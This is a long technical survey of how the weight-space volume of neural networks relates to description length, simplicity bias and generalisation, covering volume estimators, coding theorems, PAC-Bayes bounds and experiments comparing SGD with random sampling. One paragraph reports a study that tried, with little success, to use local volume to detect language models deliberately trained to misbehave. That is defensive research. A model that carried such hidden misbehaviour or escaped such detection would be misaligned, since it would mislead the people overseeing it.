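Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of Pythia 31M from its starting distribution is about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). Multiplying the exponent by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 gives a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. If the model has 31 million weights, this is 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of an ordinary floating-point number. Storing the weights with 16 bits each would take about 500 million bits.

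The figure is still possible because a weight file uses a different code, which can be shorter for a particular network. But a description longer than the file is useless for compression, and its length has two possible causes.

The first is that the estimate is too low, for the reasons above. Scherlis and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, published the software for the estimator, *Tyche* (2024), with a warning that it can lead to "dramatic underestimates" of the volume.

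The second cause is the Gaussian prior, which lengthens the code for weights that training has moved far from zero. A weight that has to lie in a range 1% of a standard deviation wide takes about 8 bits if the range is near zero, and about 39 bits if it is 6.5 standard deviations away. A perfect measurement of the local volume would still include this part of the description length.

The two causes are difficult to separate, because the estimator can add bits for large weights even when the function doesn't need them. Suppose 1,000 weights all lie three standard deviations from zero, but none affects the output. The true probability is 1, so the description length is 0 bits. But in 1,000 dimensions, a random direction from the trained weights is almost perpendicular to the line back to zero, so it misses the area where the prior is concentrated. A typical sampled direction gives an estimate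 of about 6,500 bits.

The estimate also seems too high at large tolerances. A model that gives all 50,000 tokens the same probability is within ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats of every other model. A freshly initialised language model is close to uniform, so at a tolerance of 12 nats nearly every random draw of the weights should qualify, and the minus-log volume should be close to 0 bits. If the slope of n/2 continued up to this tolerance, the estimate would fall by only about 160 million bits, leaving more than a billion. The estimator would then be missing almost all of the acceptable settings, which may lie outside the star-shaped region, or inside it in directions that the samples never take.

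Counting permuted copies of the network elsewhere in weight space cannot make up the difference, because it saves only thousands of bits per layer. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values, and their figure for Pythia does not show how much comes from each cause.

### Later tests

EleutherAI later tested whether the estimator gives useful rankings for untrained networks. It varied the nonlinear function, the scale of the weights and the number of layers, and drew 100 random networks for each combination. The researchers expected larger weights and extra layers to produce more complex functions with smaller volumes, but did not find this. They also trained networks on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks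 eventually generalised.

In another follow-up in 2025, EleutherAI tried to use local volume to detect language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. An existing method detects such models by adding random noise to their activations, which changes their behaviour more than it changes normal models' behaviour. Random changes to the weights had slightly less effect on the misbehaving models than on the normal ones, so local volume separated the two groups poorly.

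The same researchers tested whether unusual inputs have small local volumes. Detecting unusual inputs by their local volume scored 0.38, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, and the best alternative scored 0.76. The researchers plan no further work on these uses of local volume. The results concern detection, so they do not show that volume is the wrong measure of description length, but they leave the estimates with few successes outside the comparisons with poisoned networks.

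### Adding up the volume in stages

Thermodynamic integration, a method from physics, is slower but doesn't use random directions. Let Z(N) be the average of e^(−N·K) over the prior, where K again measures how much a network differs from the trained one. At N = 0, e^(−N·K) is 1 for every network, so Z is 1. As N increases, only networks with small K contribute much, so Z acts like the volume with a soft cutoff at K of roughly 1/N. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to N is the average K among networks sampled with probability proportional to the prior times e^(−N·K). A researcher can therefore estimate −ln Z at a given N by running a sampler at many values between 0 and N and integrating the average K over that range.

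For a single weight with a standard normal prior and K = w²/2, the average K is 1/(2(1 + N)). Integrating this from N = 0 to 1,000 gives ½ ln 1,001, which is 3.45 nats or about 5 bits. The sampling estimate of the learning coefficient uses only one value of N, so it gives the rate of growth but not the total.

EleutherAI's researchers expected Palamedes, a program that uses this method, to be much more precise than Tyche, but it was still unfinished in April 2025. It relies on Langevin sampling, so it would share the failures that Hitchcock and Hoogland found in some Langevin samplers. Pakman and colleagues use another technique from physics, Wang–Landau sampling, to estimate how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy in networks with binary weights.

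### Infinitely wide networks

For very wide networks, we can calculate the total volume without searching weight space. The output is a sum of many small contributions from the hidden units, so if the weights are random and the width goes to infinity, the outputs for any fixed list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. Its covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together, depends only on the inputs and the architecture.

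Bernstein and Yue use this to calculate the probability that a random network gives each of n inputs the correct yes-or-no label. The label is the sign of the output, so the probability is

P = the chance that a draw from the normal distribution with covariance Σ has the required signs

The points with a given pattern of signs form an orthant, the n-dimensional version of a quadrant, and P is a Gaussian orthant probability. P includes all the weight settings that give these labels, wherever they lie in weight space.

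If a network's outputs on two inputs have correlation ρ, both outputs are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Bernstein and Yue give the correlations for ReLU networks, and the table applies them to two perpendicular inputs.

| Network | Correlation of the two outputs | Bits for labels "yes, yes" | Bits for labels "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.32 | 1.73 | 2.33 |
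| Six hidden layers | 0.78 | 1.35 | 3.21 |

Deeper networks of this kind tend to give different inputs similar outputs, so labels that agree take fewer bits to describe and labels that differ take more. Bernstein and Yue describe two extremes for n inputs. If the architecture produces no correlation between different inputs, every set of labels takes n bits and the network can only memorise them. If outputs are perfectly correlated for inputs with the same label and perfectly opposed for inputs with different labels, the labels take 1 bit in total, whatever n is.

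The formula for P is exact but hard to evaluate for large n. Bernstein and Yue rewrite P as 2^(−n) times an average over random draws, which they estimate with 10,000 samples. Three runs with different random seeds gave similar results, which they take as a sign that the average has converged. This is weak evidence, because samples of the radius also agree with each other while all being far too small. Bernstein and Yue also prove an upper bound on the minus-log volume that needs no sampling, but this bound is never below n/5 nats, or about 0.29 bits per input.

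They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. As they expected, the estimated description length was shortest for telling 0 from 1, longer for telling odd digits from even ones, and longest for random labels.

Skalse and Louis, with Chris Mingard and Guillermo Valle-Pérez, also use normal distributions of this kind to estimate how likely a random network is to compute a particular function, given that it fits the training set.

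Bernstein and Yue's version of the method handles only yes-or-no labels and ignores how confident the network is. The method describes a network's behaviour only on the listed inputs. A longer list describes the function more fully, but for 60,000 images the matrix Σ has 3.6 billion entries. The normal distribution is exact only at infinite width. For a real network, the relative error in a probability as small as 2^(−1,000) could be large even if the distribution approximates typical outputs well.

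## Whether simple functions occupy large volumes

Functions that leave units idle have more weight settings than functions that need every unit, so they have shorter codes. If simple functions of every kind likewise had more weight settings, minus-log volume would nearly equal Kolmogorov complexity. There is a theorem to this effect for random computer programs. For neural networks, only half of the theorem holds in general, and whether the other half holds depends on the architecture and the prior.

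### The coding theorem

Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads random bits one at a time until it has a complete program, and then runs it. It reads a particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L). The probability P(x) that it outputs x is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that output x. If the shortest such program has K(x) bits, P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

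In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proved that P(x) is not much larger than this. His coding theorem is

−log₂ P(x) = K(x) + O(1)

where O(1) is a bounded amount that depends on the computer but not on x.

Levin's proof shows that any probable output has a short program, even when most of its probability comes from long programs. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total, for each output, of the probabilities of the programs that have produced it. Whenever the total for x reaches a power of two, 2^(−k), for the first time, the procedure assigns x a codeword of k + 1 bits. The codewords for x take up at most P(x) of the Kraft sum, so there is room for every output. Bob can run the same procedure to decode a codeword. The shortest codeword for x is at most two bits longer than −log₂ P(x), and the procedure itself has a fixed length. For example, if 2⁴⁰ programs of 100 bits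 each output x, their probabilities total 2^(−60), so x has a description of at most 62 bits plus the fixed length of the procedure.

Bushnaq uses a version in which all programs have the same length and are equally likely. He points out that the unused bits already make this prior favor short programs, as they did in the random strings with an "END" marker.

### The half that holds for networks

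The earlier ceiling on Kolmogorov complexity gives half of the theorem for networks. K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) + c, where c is the number of bits that describe the architecture, the prior and the grid. Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Complex functions therefore cannot have large volumes, but some simple functions can also have small ones. Simple outputs are probable on a universal computer because it can run any short program. The volumes in a network depend on its architecture, as in the earlier example of the function 1,000x in a network of 1,000 linear units.

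The inequality is also too weak to use on small networks. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs has 2⁷ = 128 outputs, so 128 bits are enough to list them, and K(f) is never much larger than that. If c is 500 bits, the upper bound on P(f) is above 1 for every such function.

In 2018, Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis proposed a version that researchers can test:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

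K̃(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity, for example from a file compressor. The constants a and b depend on the map from inputs to outputs, but not on the individual output. Dingle and colleagues found that the formula works well for maps as different as the one from RNA sequences to folded shapes and one for pricing financial options. Valle Pérez and colleagues then applied it to the parameter-function map. They list five conditions:

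- The map must be simple, which means that describing it takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have more inputs than others.
- The number of possible outputs must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear, because linear maps show no bias.
- The map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. A short program can generate these, but a compressor treats them as random.

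Networks meet the simplicity condition because a short program can read the weights, put them into the architecture and evaluate the network at every input. For n yes-or-no inputs, the length of this program grows as the logarithm of n, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the condition about pseudorandom outputs the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report that no function in their samples had both high probability and high complexity.

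Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, roughly estimate the slope a as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can compute, divided by the highest complexity among them. For example, if a network can compute 2¹²⁸ functions and the highest measured complexity is 160, then a is 0.8. Raising a function's complexity by 50 then lowers the upper bound on its volume by a factor of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

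They also point out three weaknesses of the formula. The proof covers only the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large, so there is no full explanation of why compressors work so well on small systems. The formula gives nearly the same probability for a function whatever the network, so it may miss differences between architectures. It also does not show that any bias exists, because the limit would hold even if all 2¹²⁸ functions had probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

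### What a single unit can and cannot compute

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that a single unit is biased toward simple functions. The unit takes n inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive. It has no bias term, and flipping the sign of any weight doesn't change the prior probability of the weight setting. The number of input combinations for which the unit outputs 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

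The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. For any given sizes, the 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different number of 1s.

Few functions output 1 for very few inputs, while many output 1 for about half of them, so each function with very few 1s gets a larger share of the probability. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128, so its minus-log volume is 7 bits. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one input, and their minus-log volume is 9.8 bits on average.

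With two inputs, we can work out every function's volume. The table assumes that the two weights come from the same symmetric distribution.

| Function | Inputs with output 1 | Probability | Minus-log volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| x₁ or x₂ | 3 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| x₁ | 2 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| x₂ | 2 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
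| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The last two functions have short descriptions but zero volume. The unit cannot compute "x₁ and x₂" because at least one weight would have to be positive, and the unit would then also output 1 when only that input is 1. With a bias term, the unit could compute this function, but even then no single unit can compute "exactly one of x₁ and x₂". Both functions satisfy the simplicity formula because it sets no minimum volume.

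The theorem also concerns only how balanced the outputs are, which is a crude measure of simplicity. "Output the third input" is a simple function, but half its outputs are 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues sampled random units with seven inputs and often found a further bias, among functions with the same number of 1s, towards those whose output lists compress well. This bias was weaker for uniformly distributed weights than for Gaussian ones. They also prove that, in very wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards unbalanced outputs. This is consistent with Bernstein and Yue's result that labels that agree take fewer bits in deeper networks.

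### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the simplicity formula on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The network has 2,001 weights and biases, which would take about 64,000 bits to store at 32 bits each, and it can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They drew weight settings at random, recorded each network's 128 outputs and counted how often each function appeared. They drew 10 billion settings from one prior and 10 million from each of several others. The choice of prior had little effect on the distribution of probabilities.

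They ranked the functions from most to least frequent and found that the function of rank r has a probability close to

P(r) = 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(88.7r)

This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in a language. The formula has no adjustable constants.

| Rank of the function | Probability | Minus-log volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.4 bits |
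| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 26.4 bits |
| 2¹²⁸ (last) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 134.5 bits |

If this law holds for all the functions, Alice needs about 70 bits on average to send the function of a random network, compared with 128 bits to list its outputs. Only about 1% of the functions take fewer than 128 bits, but random networks nearly always compute one of these. The remaining 99% take up to 6.5 bits more than listing their outputs would.

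However, most of the law is extrapolation. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion samples can cover at most ten. A function of rank 100 million has a probability of about one in 9 billion, so it would appear about once. By the same law, functions up to that rank account for only about a fifth of all random draws.

To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and applied a version of the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the basis of many file compressors. The algorithm splits a string into words, starting a new one whenever it meets a pattern it has not seen before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. A string that splits into 13 words forwards and 11 backwards has a complexity of 84. The two constant functions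 have a complexity of 7 by definition.

In a sample of 100 million weight settings, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The researchers got similar results with other measures of complexity, such as the size of a short logical formula for the function or how often changing one input changes the output. These measures correlate, but a function can be regular by one and not by another. Lempel–Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, although the researchers argue that this makes little difference for simple orders.

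The experiment is good evidence that functions with large volumes are simple, but much weaker evidence that simple functions have large volumes. A simple function with probability 10^(−20) would almost certainly not appear in the sample, so the experiment would miss this exception. Researchers could test the second claim by listing the functions computed by short programs and estimating each volume directly, since there are fewer than 2²¹ (about two million) programs of at most 20 bits.

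Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks with two hidden layers produce more complex functions than a single unit does, probably because the networks can compute more functions. As the number of hidden layers grows from two to eight, the range of functions hardly changes, and the sampled functions become simpler.

To test a larger network, they drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each one labelled 1,000 photographs. No set of 1,000 labels would recur often enough to estimate its probability by counting, so they used the normal distribution for infinitely wide networks instead. They measured complexity as the proportion of images that have a nearby image the network labels differently. Less complex sets of labels were more probable. However, this measure is closer to smoothness than to program length. The test also could not reveal simple functions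 with tiny volumes, because random draws are very unlikely to produce them.

### The chaotic regime

The bias is stronger in some networks than in others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied tanh networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They drew the weights from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. In deep tanh networks with large random weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so two inputs that differ in one bit can produce nearly unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime.

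The researchers drew 100 million weight settings for each distribution. The bias towards simple functions was as strong as in ReLU networks when the standard deviation was 1, but it weakened as the standard deviation increased. In ReLU networks, changing the standard deviation made almost no difference.

Grouping the functions by complexity makes the effect clearer. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if all functions were equally likely, about half of all draws would be functions of the highest complexity. If a function's probability instead falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at a weight standard deviation of 1. At a standard deviation of 8, random networks mostly computed complex functions.

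Even there, the researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. The average probability is 2^(−128), so the simplest functions have a minus-log volume of about 45 bits. Under Zipf's law, which describes the networks with a strong bias, the most probable function has a minus-log volume of only 6.5 bits.

Changing one number in the prior can thus add nearly 40 bits to the description of a function as simple as "always no". The network with large weights still meets all five conditions for the simplicity formula, because its prior takes hardly any more bits to describe. The conditions therefore limit the volumes of complex functions without ensuring that simple functions have large ones. In the same experiments, networks with the weaker bias also did worse on new inputs after training when the function they had to learn was simple.

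### Exchanging networks and programs

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language only up to a constant, because a program in one language can simulate another. Bushnaq asks whether a neural network could count as one more language. He uses programs with limited running time and memory, since a network also does a limited amount of computation. Switching from one computer with such limits to another adds the length of a simulator to the description and takes somewhat more time and memory.

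His two conjectures compare a learner that averages over weight settings with one that averages over programs. Both learners update their predictions by Bayes' rule after each label.

The conjecture about replacing networks with programs is that, for any weight setting, a learner that uses programs predicts labels with a total error that exceeds the network's by at most the sum of three terms: the minus-log volume around that weight setting, the length of a program that describes the architecture, and a small rounding error per label. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network as precisely as necessary. The conjecture corresponds to the half of the coding theorem that holds for networks, since it implies that a function with a large volume is easy for the learner that uses programs to predict.

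The conjecture about replacing programs with networks is that, for any program within the limits, the learner that uses weight settings does almost as well. Its total error exceeds the program's by at most the sum of the program's length, a fixed number of bits for setting up a simulated computer inside the network, and a small tolerance per label. If this were true, no function with a short, fast program would need many more bits in weight space than the program does. If both conjectures were true, choosing networks over programs would be almost like choosing one programming language over another.

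Bushnaq doubts that networks can replace programs in general. His definition of a network includes any family of functions with adjustable weights, even polynomials, and he does not expect random polynomials to behave like random programs. For example, a short program can compute whether the whole-number part of x is odd. Its output changes 99 times between 0 and 100. A polynomial of degree 10 can cross a threshold at most ten times, so no choice of coefficients computes this function, and its volume is zero.

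Some architectures can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, including recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, and transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq initially thought that this ability would be enough, but the proof for transformers was harder than he expected because weights that the simulated program does not use still send signals into the rest of the calculation unless other weights block them. Fixing the blocking weights takes bits, just as the zeros for spare units do.

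In Bushnaq's attempts, the length of the program always ended up multiplied by a number greater than 1. If that number were 2, the bound, apart from its fixed part, would be 2,000 bits for a program of 1,000 bits and 20,000 bits for a program of 10,000 bits. The difference grows with the length of the program, so no constant could cover it. Doubling every length would not change which functions count as simpler, but a learner would need about twice as much evidence before it accepted a more complex function. Bushnaq does not know whether a better construction would remove the multiplier or whether the architecture needs some further property.

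### A machine that prefers x⁴ to 1

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, disputes the suggestion that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. The theory shows that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner favours regions with a low learning coefficient. Skalse objects that these degenerate regions need not compute simple functions, because that depends on the parameter-function map.

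His counterexample is a machine with 15 weights that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example is that f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would consider the constant 1 the simplest. But the constant needs five weights whose product is 1, while x⁴ needs only one weight equal to 1 and leaves the other weights freer. Skalse concludes that this machine favours x⁴.

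We can check this by computing volumes. Suppose each weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each of the five coefficients must be within 0.01 of its target. The coefficients of x³, x² and x are 0 for both functions, so only the other two can make the volumes differ.

| Function | θ₁ within 0.01 of its target | Product of the last five weights within 0.01 of its target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
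| x⁴ | 0.48% | 25% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.084% | 0.0007% |

The function x⁴ is about 180 times as probable as the constant function 1, so its description is about 7.5 bits shorter. A product of five weights is near zero if any one of them is small, but it is near 1 only for certain combinations of all five.

The learning coefficient λ does not account for this, although Skalse says that it is lowest for x⁴. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether its target is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant. They differ in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the advantage of x⁴ grows only as the fourth power of ln(1/ε). The counterexample is weaker against λ than Skalse intended, but it does work against volume as a measure of simplicity.

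Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, replied that the coefficient measures how hard it is to represent something with a particular model, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of the model. He agreed that one could build a machine in which the two differ. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how any model with more weights than data can generalise, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism.

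Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory called *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, also replied. He called the polynomial machine pathological and expected a reasonable correlation between the learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse accepted both points. He considers the correlation almost certain for neural networks, but says it has to come from facts about their parameter-function map that the theory does not provide.

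A third commenter asked why Kolmogorov complexity should be the standard, arguing that if networks learn functions that are simple by the learning coefficient, a theory based on that coefficient describes them better. Skalse answered that networks usually learn functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, because otherwise they could not generalise well. This assumes that real problems mostly have simple solutions, which he acknowledges is a claim about the world that cannot be proved mathematically.

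The polynomial machine is artificial because each power of x has its own weights, so the builder decides which functions get the most freedom. In an ordinary layer, the units are interchangeable, and a function gains volume by leaving any unit unused. This makes an accidental preference like the one for x⁴ less likely in a neural network, but does not rule it out, as the single unit and the chaotic networks show. The simplicity formula does not rule it out either, because 1 and x⁴ are both simple enough that the formula allows them large volumes.

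Skalse thinks a network's function f has a probability of very roughly 2^(−K(f)), which would make minus-log volume a good stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity K(f). He bases this on experiments like those with seven inputs, but concedes that they do not establish which measure of complexity networks follow. For fully connected networks, he expects the measure to be close to the size of the smallest logical circuit that computes the function, and he lists testing this as future research.

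## Volume, training and generalisation

A function that fits the training examples and has a short description should do well on new inputs because there are few short descriptions. Among a handful of functions, a bad one is unlikely to fit all the examples by luck, but among an enormous number, some bad ones almost certainly will. Volume makes this argument precise for networks with random weights. But engineers train their networks instead of drawing the weights at random, so it also matters whether training finds functions with large volumes.

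### How volume limits the error

A function that mislabels a fraction r of new inputs has probability (1 − r)ⁿ of labelling all n independent training examples correctly, which is at most e^(−rn). For r = 3.5% and n = 10,000, this bound is about 10^(−152).

Now let Alice go through her shared random draws until a network fits the training set. She and Bob chose the seed before they saw any examples, so the examples had no influence on the list of draws. If a random network fits them with probability P, she checks about 1/P networks. The chance that one of these has an error rate above r and still fits is at most about e^(−rn)/P. This is below a small number δ once r reaches

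(−ln P + ln(1/δ)) / n

Pakman and colleagues also describe the search as a choice from a list of about 1/P candidates. The number of examples Alice needs therefore grows with −log P, not with the number of weights.

This sketch ignores the fact that P depends on the examples. The PAC-Bayes theorem, which goes back to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s, deals with this properly (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Valle Pérez and colleagues apply it to neural networks in the realisable case, where some weight setting fits all the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples,

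mean test error of the fitting weight settings ≤ (−ln P + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The mean gives each fitting setting a weight in proportion to its prior probability.

Suppose the labels for 10,000 examples come from the function with three working units out of 100, whose minus-log volume is 500 bits. Every weight setting that computes this function fits the data, so P is at least 2^(−500) and −ln P is at most 347. With δ = 0.05, the other term is 12.9, and the bound is 359.5/9,999, or about 3.6%.

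If Alice knew only that one weight vector fits, she would have to use its 4,400 bits, and the error bound would be 31%. The code that sends the narrow network directly takes 136 bits and gives a bound of 1.1%, but that bound applies to networks drawn from that code. For 10,000 random yes-or-no labels, P is about 2^(−10,000) and the bound is 69%. This is above the 50% error of guessing, as expected, because random labels leave nothing to learn.

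The theorem is about the average weight setting that fits the training data, so individual settings can still generalise badly. The poisoned networks, for example, fit all their training photographs but failed on most new ones. The theorem covers the setting that training finds only if training picks settings much as random drawing would.

Wilson's bound for compressed files has a sharper counterpart for functions that fit all the training data. If the weights lie on a grid, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits the n examples has an error of at most

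(−ln P(f) + ln(1/δ)) / n

A 500-bit function that fits 10,000 examples has an error of at most 3.5%, however Alice found it. But to use this bound she has to know the volume of the function she found, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound only requires the target to have a large volume.

### Random networks with real-valued weights

Real-valued weights are a problem for both bounds, because a function that leaves units spare then has zero probability. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve it with a tolerance. They draw a ReLU network at random from all those with weights between −M and M whose outputs lie within τ of every training label. The network has depth D and W units per layer. If a smaller network of width w and depth d matches the target to within τ/2, the random network misses by more than τ on a share of new inputs that is of order

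wdWD / n

up to constants and logarithms. For a network with three layers of 1,000 units and a target that needs three layers of 10, wdWD is 90,000, while the number of weights is about two million.

The factor d comes from using real-valued weights. Small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deep target network needs more precise weights. The formula that Madhow and Wang prove leaves a wide margin for this. In the same example, with ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1 and τ = 0.01, it allows up to 96 bits for each weight that matters, compared with 4 bits for the grid with 16 values.

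They also let an adversary change m of the labels. A random network that fits the false labels still mostly agrees with the true function on other inputs, and the rate becomes W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed share of the labels is false, this bound is of order W times that share, so with 1,000 units per layer it is useful only when well under one label in 1,000 is false.

### A million training runs

Engineers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. SGD repeatedly takes a small batch of training examples and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss on them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD finds each function with a probability proportional to its volume.

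They compared two probabilities for each function f that fits the training set. The Bayesian probability is P(f)/P, the chance that a random network computes f given that it fits the training set. The SGD probability is the share of training runs, each from a new random start, that end at f.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 possible functions. They trained a million networks, stopping each when it first labelled all the training images correctly. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from the normal distribution that describes infinitely wide networks.

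The two samples were very similar:

- The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples.
- The samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws.
- A few tens of functions, the same ones in both samples, made up 90% of the probability.
- The two probabilities of a function typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average Bayesian probability of a fitting function is only about 10^(−30).

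Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that the bias towards functions that generalise is mostly present before training begins. They attribute this to volumes differing by so many orders of magnitude that the set of starting points from which SGD reaches a function should grow with the function's volume, whatever else affects training.

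The agreement may be less remarkable than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to a product of 100 error rates. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will then give similar probabilities to hundreds of functions. The Bayesian probabilities are also approximate, because they are calculated for infinitely wide networks.

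The agreement was much weaker when 20% of the training images had random labels. SGD's average error was then 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the SGD probability. Most SGD runs therefore ended at functions that would be unlikely to appear in a million random draws from the networks that fit the training data.

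The details of the training algorithm also affect generalisation. With the Adam algorithm, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. The prior and the training set were the same each time, so the volumes cannot explain these differences. Mingard and colleagues treat them as secondary effects. They argue that volume explains why networks with so many weights generalise at all, and that tuning explains why some generalise better than others.

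### Guessing weights until they fit

For small training sets, researchers can sample real networks at random instead of using the infinite-width approximation. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Guess and Check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network labels all the training images correctly. Coin flips would label 16 images correctly about once in 65,536 tries and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion, so the method quickly becomes too slow as the training set grows.

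Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits or colour photographs after seeing 2 to 32 examples. The network could fit the training images and still mislabel all 10,000 test images, yet networks with guessed weights did about as well as those trained with SGD. They concluded that settings that generalise well occupy more of weight space than settings that don't. They named this the volume hypothesis.

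However, Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only within groups with similar training loss. A network can label every image correctly by a narrow or a wide margin, and a wider margin gives a lower loss. They say that without these groups SGD would do much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. Their comparison therefore covers only the part of the fitting region where the loss is similar to that of the trained networks, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound averages over the whole region.

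Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and disputed its conclusion. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that correctly labelled 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Starting weights | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and Check | uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
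| SGD | standard scaling for ReLU networks | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues started SGD from the same wide distribution they used for guessing. Peleg and Hein explain that large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the labels are right. The gradients then vanish, and training stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to the examples. Guess and Check is unaffected, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the labels.

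Peleg and Hein also object to how Chiang and colleagues adjusted the loss for the size of the weights, which was to divide the outputs by the product of the layers' norms (a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). They argue that this is misleading when networks have different widths, and divide instead by the output's greatest sensitivity to changes in the input, measured on the training and test images. At a fixed adjusted loss, guessed networks improve with width under the earlier adjustment but get worse under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore rely mainly on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which needs no adjustment.

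Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already labelled every training image correctly. SGD almost always improved the networks' accuracy on new images. They conclude that functions that generalise well occupy only a small part of the fitting region.

The results on width and depth come from LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. Wider networks did better after SGD, but guessed networks were about as accurate at every width, and the probability P of fitting the data hardly changed. Adding layers lowered P and made guessed networks less accurate, while networks trained with SGD did no better or got worse.

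The guessed networks were less accurate where P was smaller, as the PAC-Bayes argument suggests. The bound itself guarantees almost nothing here. With 16 examples and δ = 0.05, it would allow an error of 43% even if every random network fitted the data, while the guessed networks had an average error of 17%.

### Density estimates from physics

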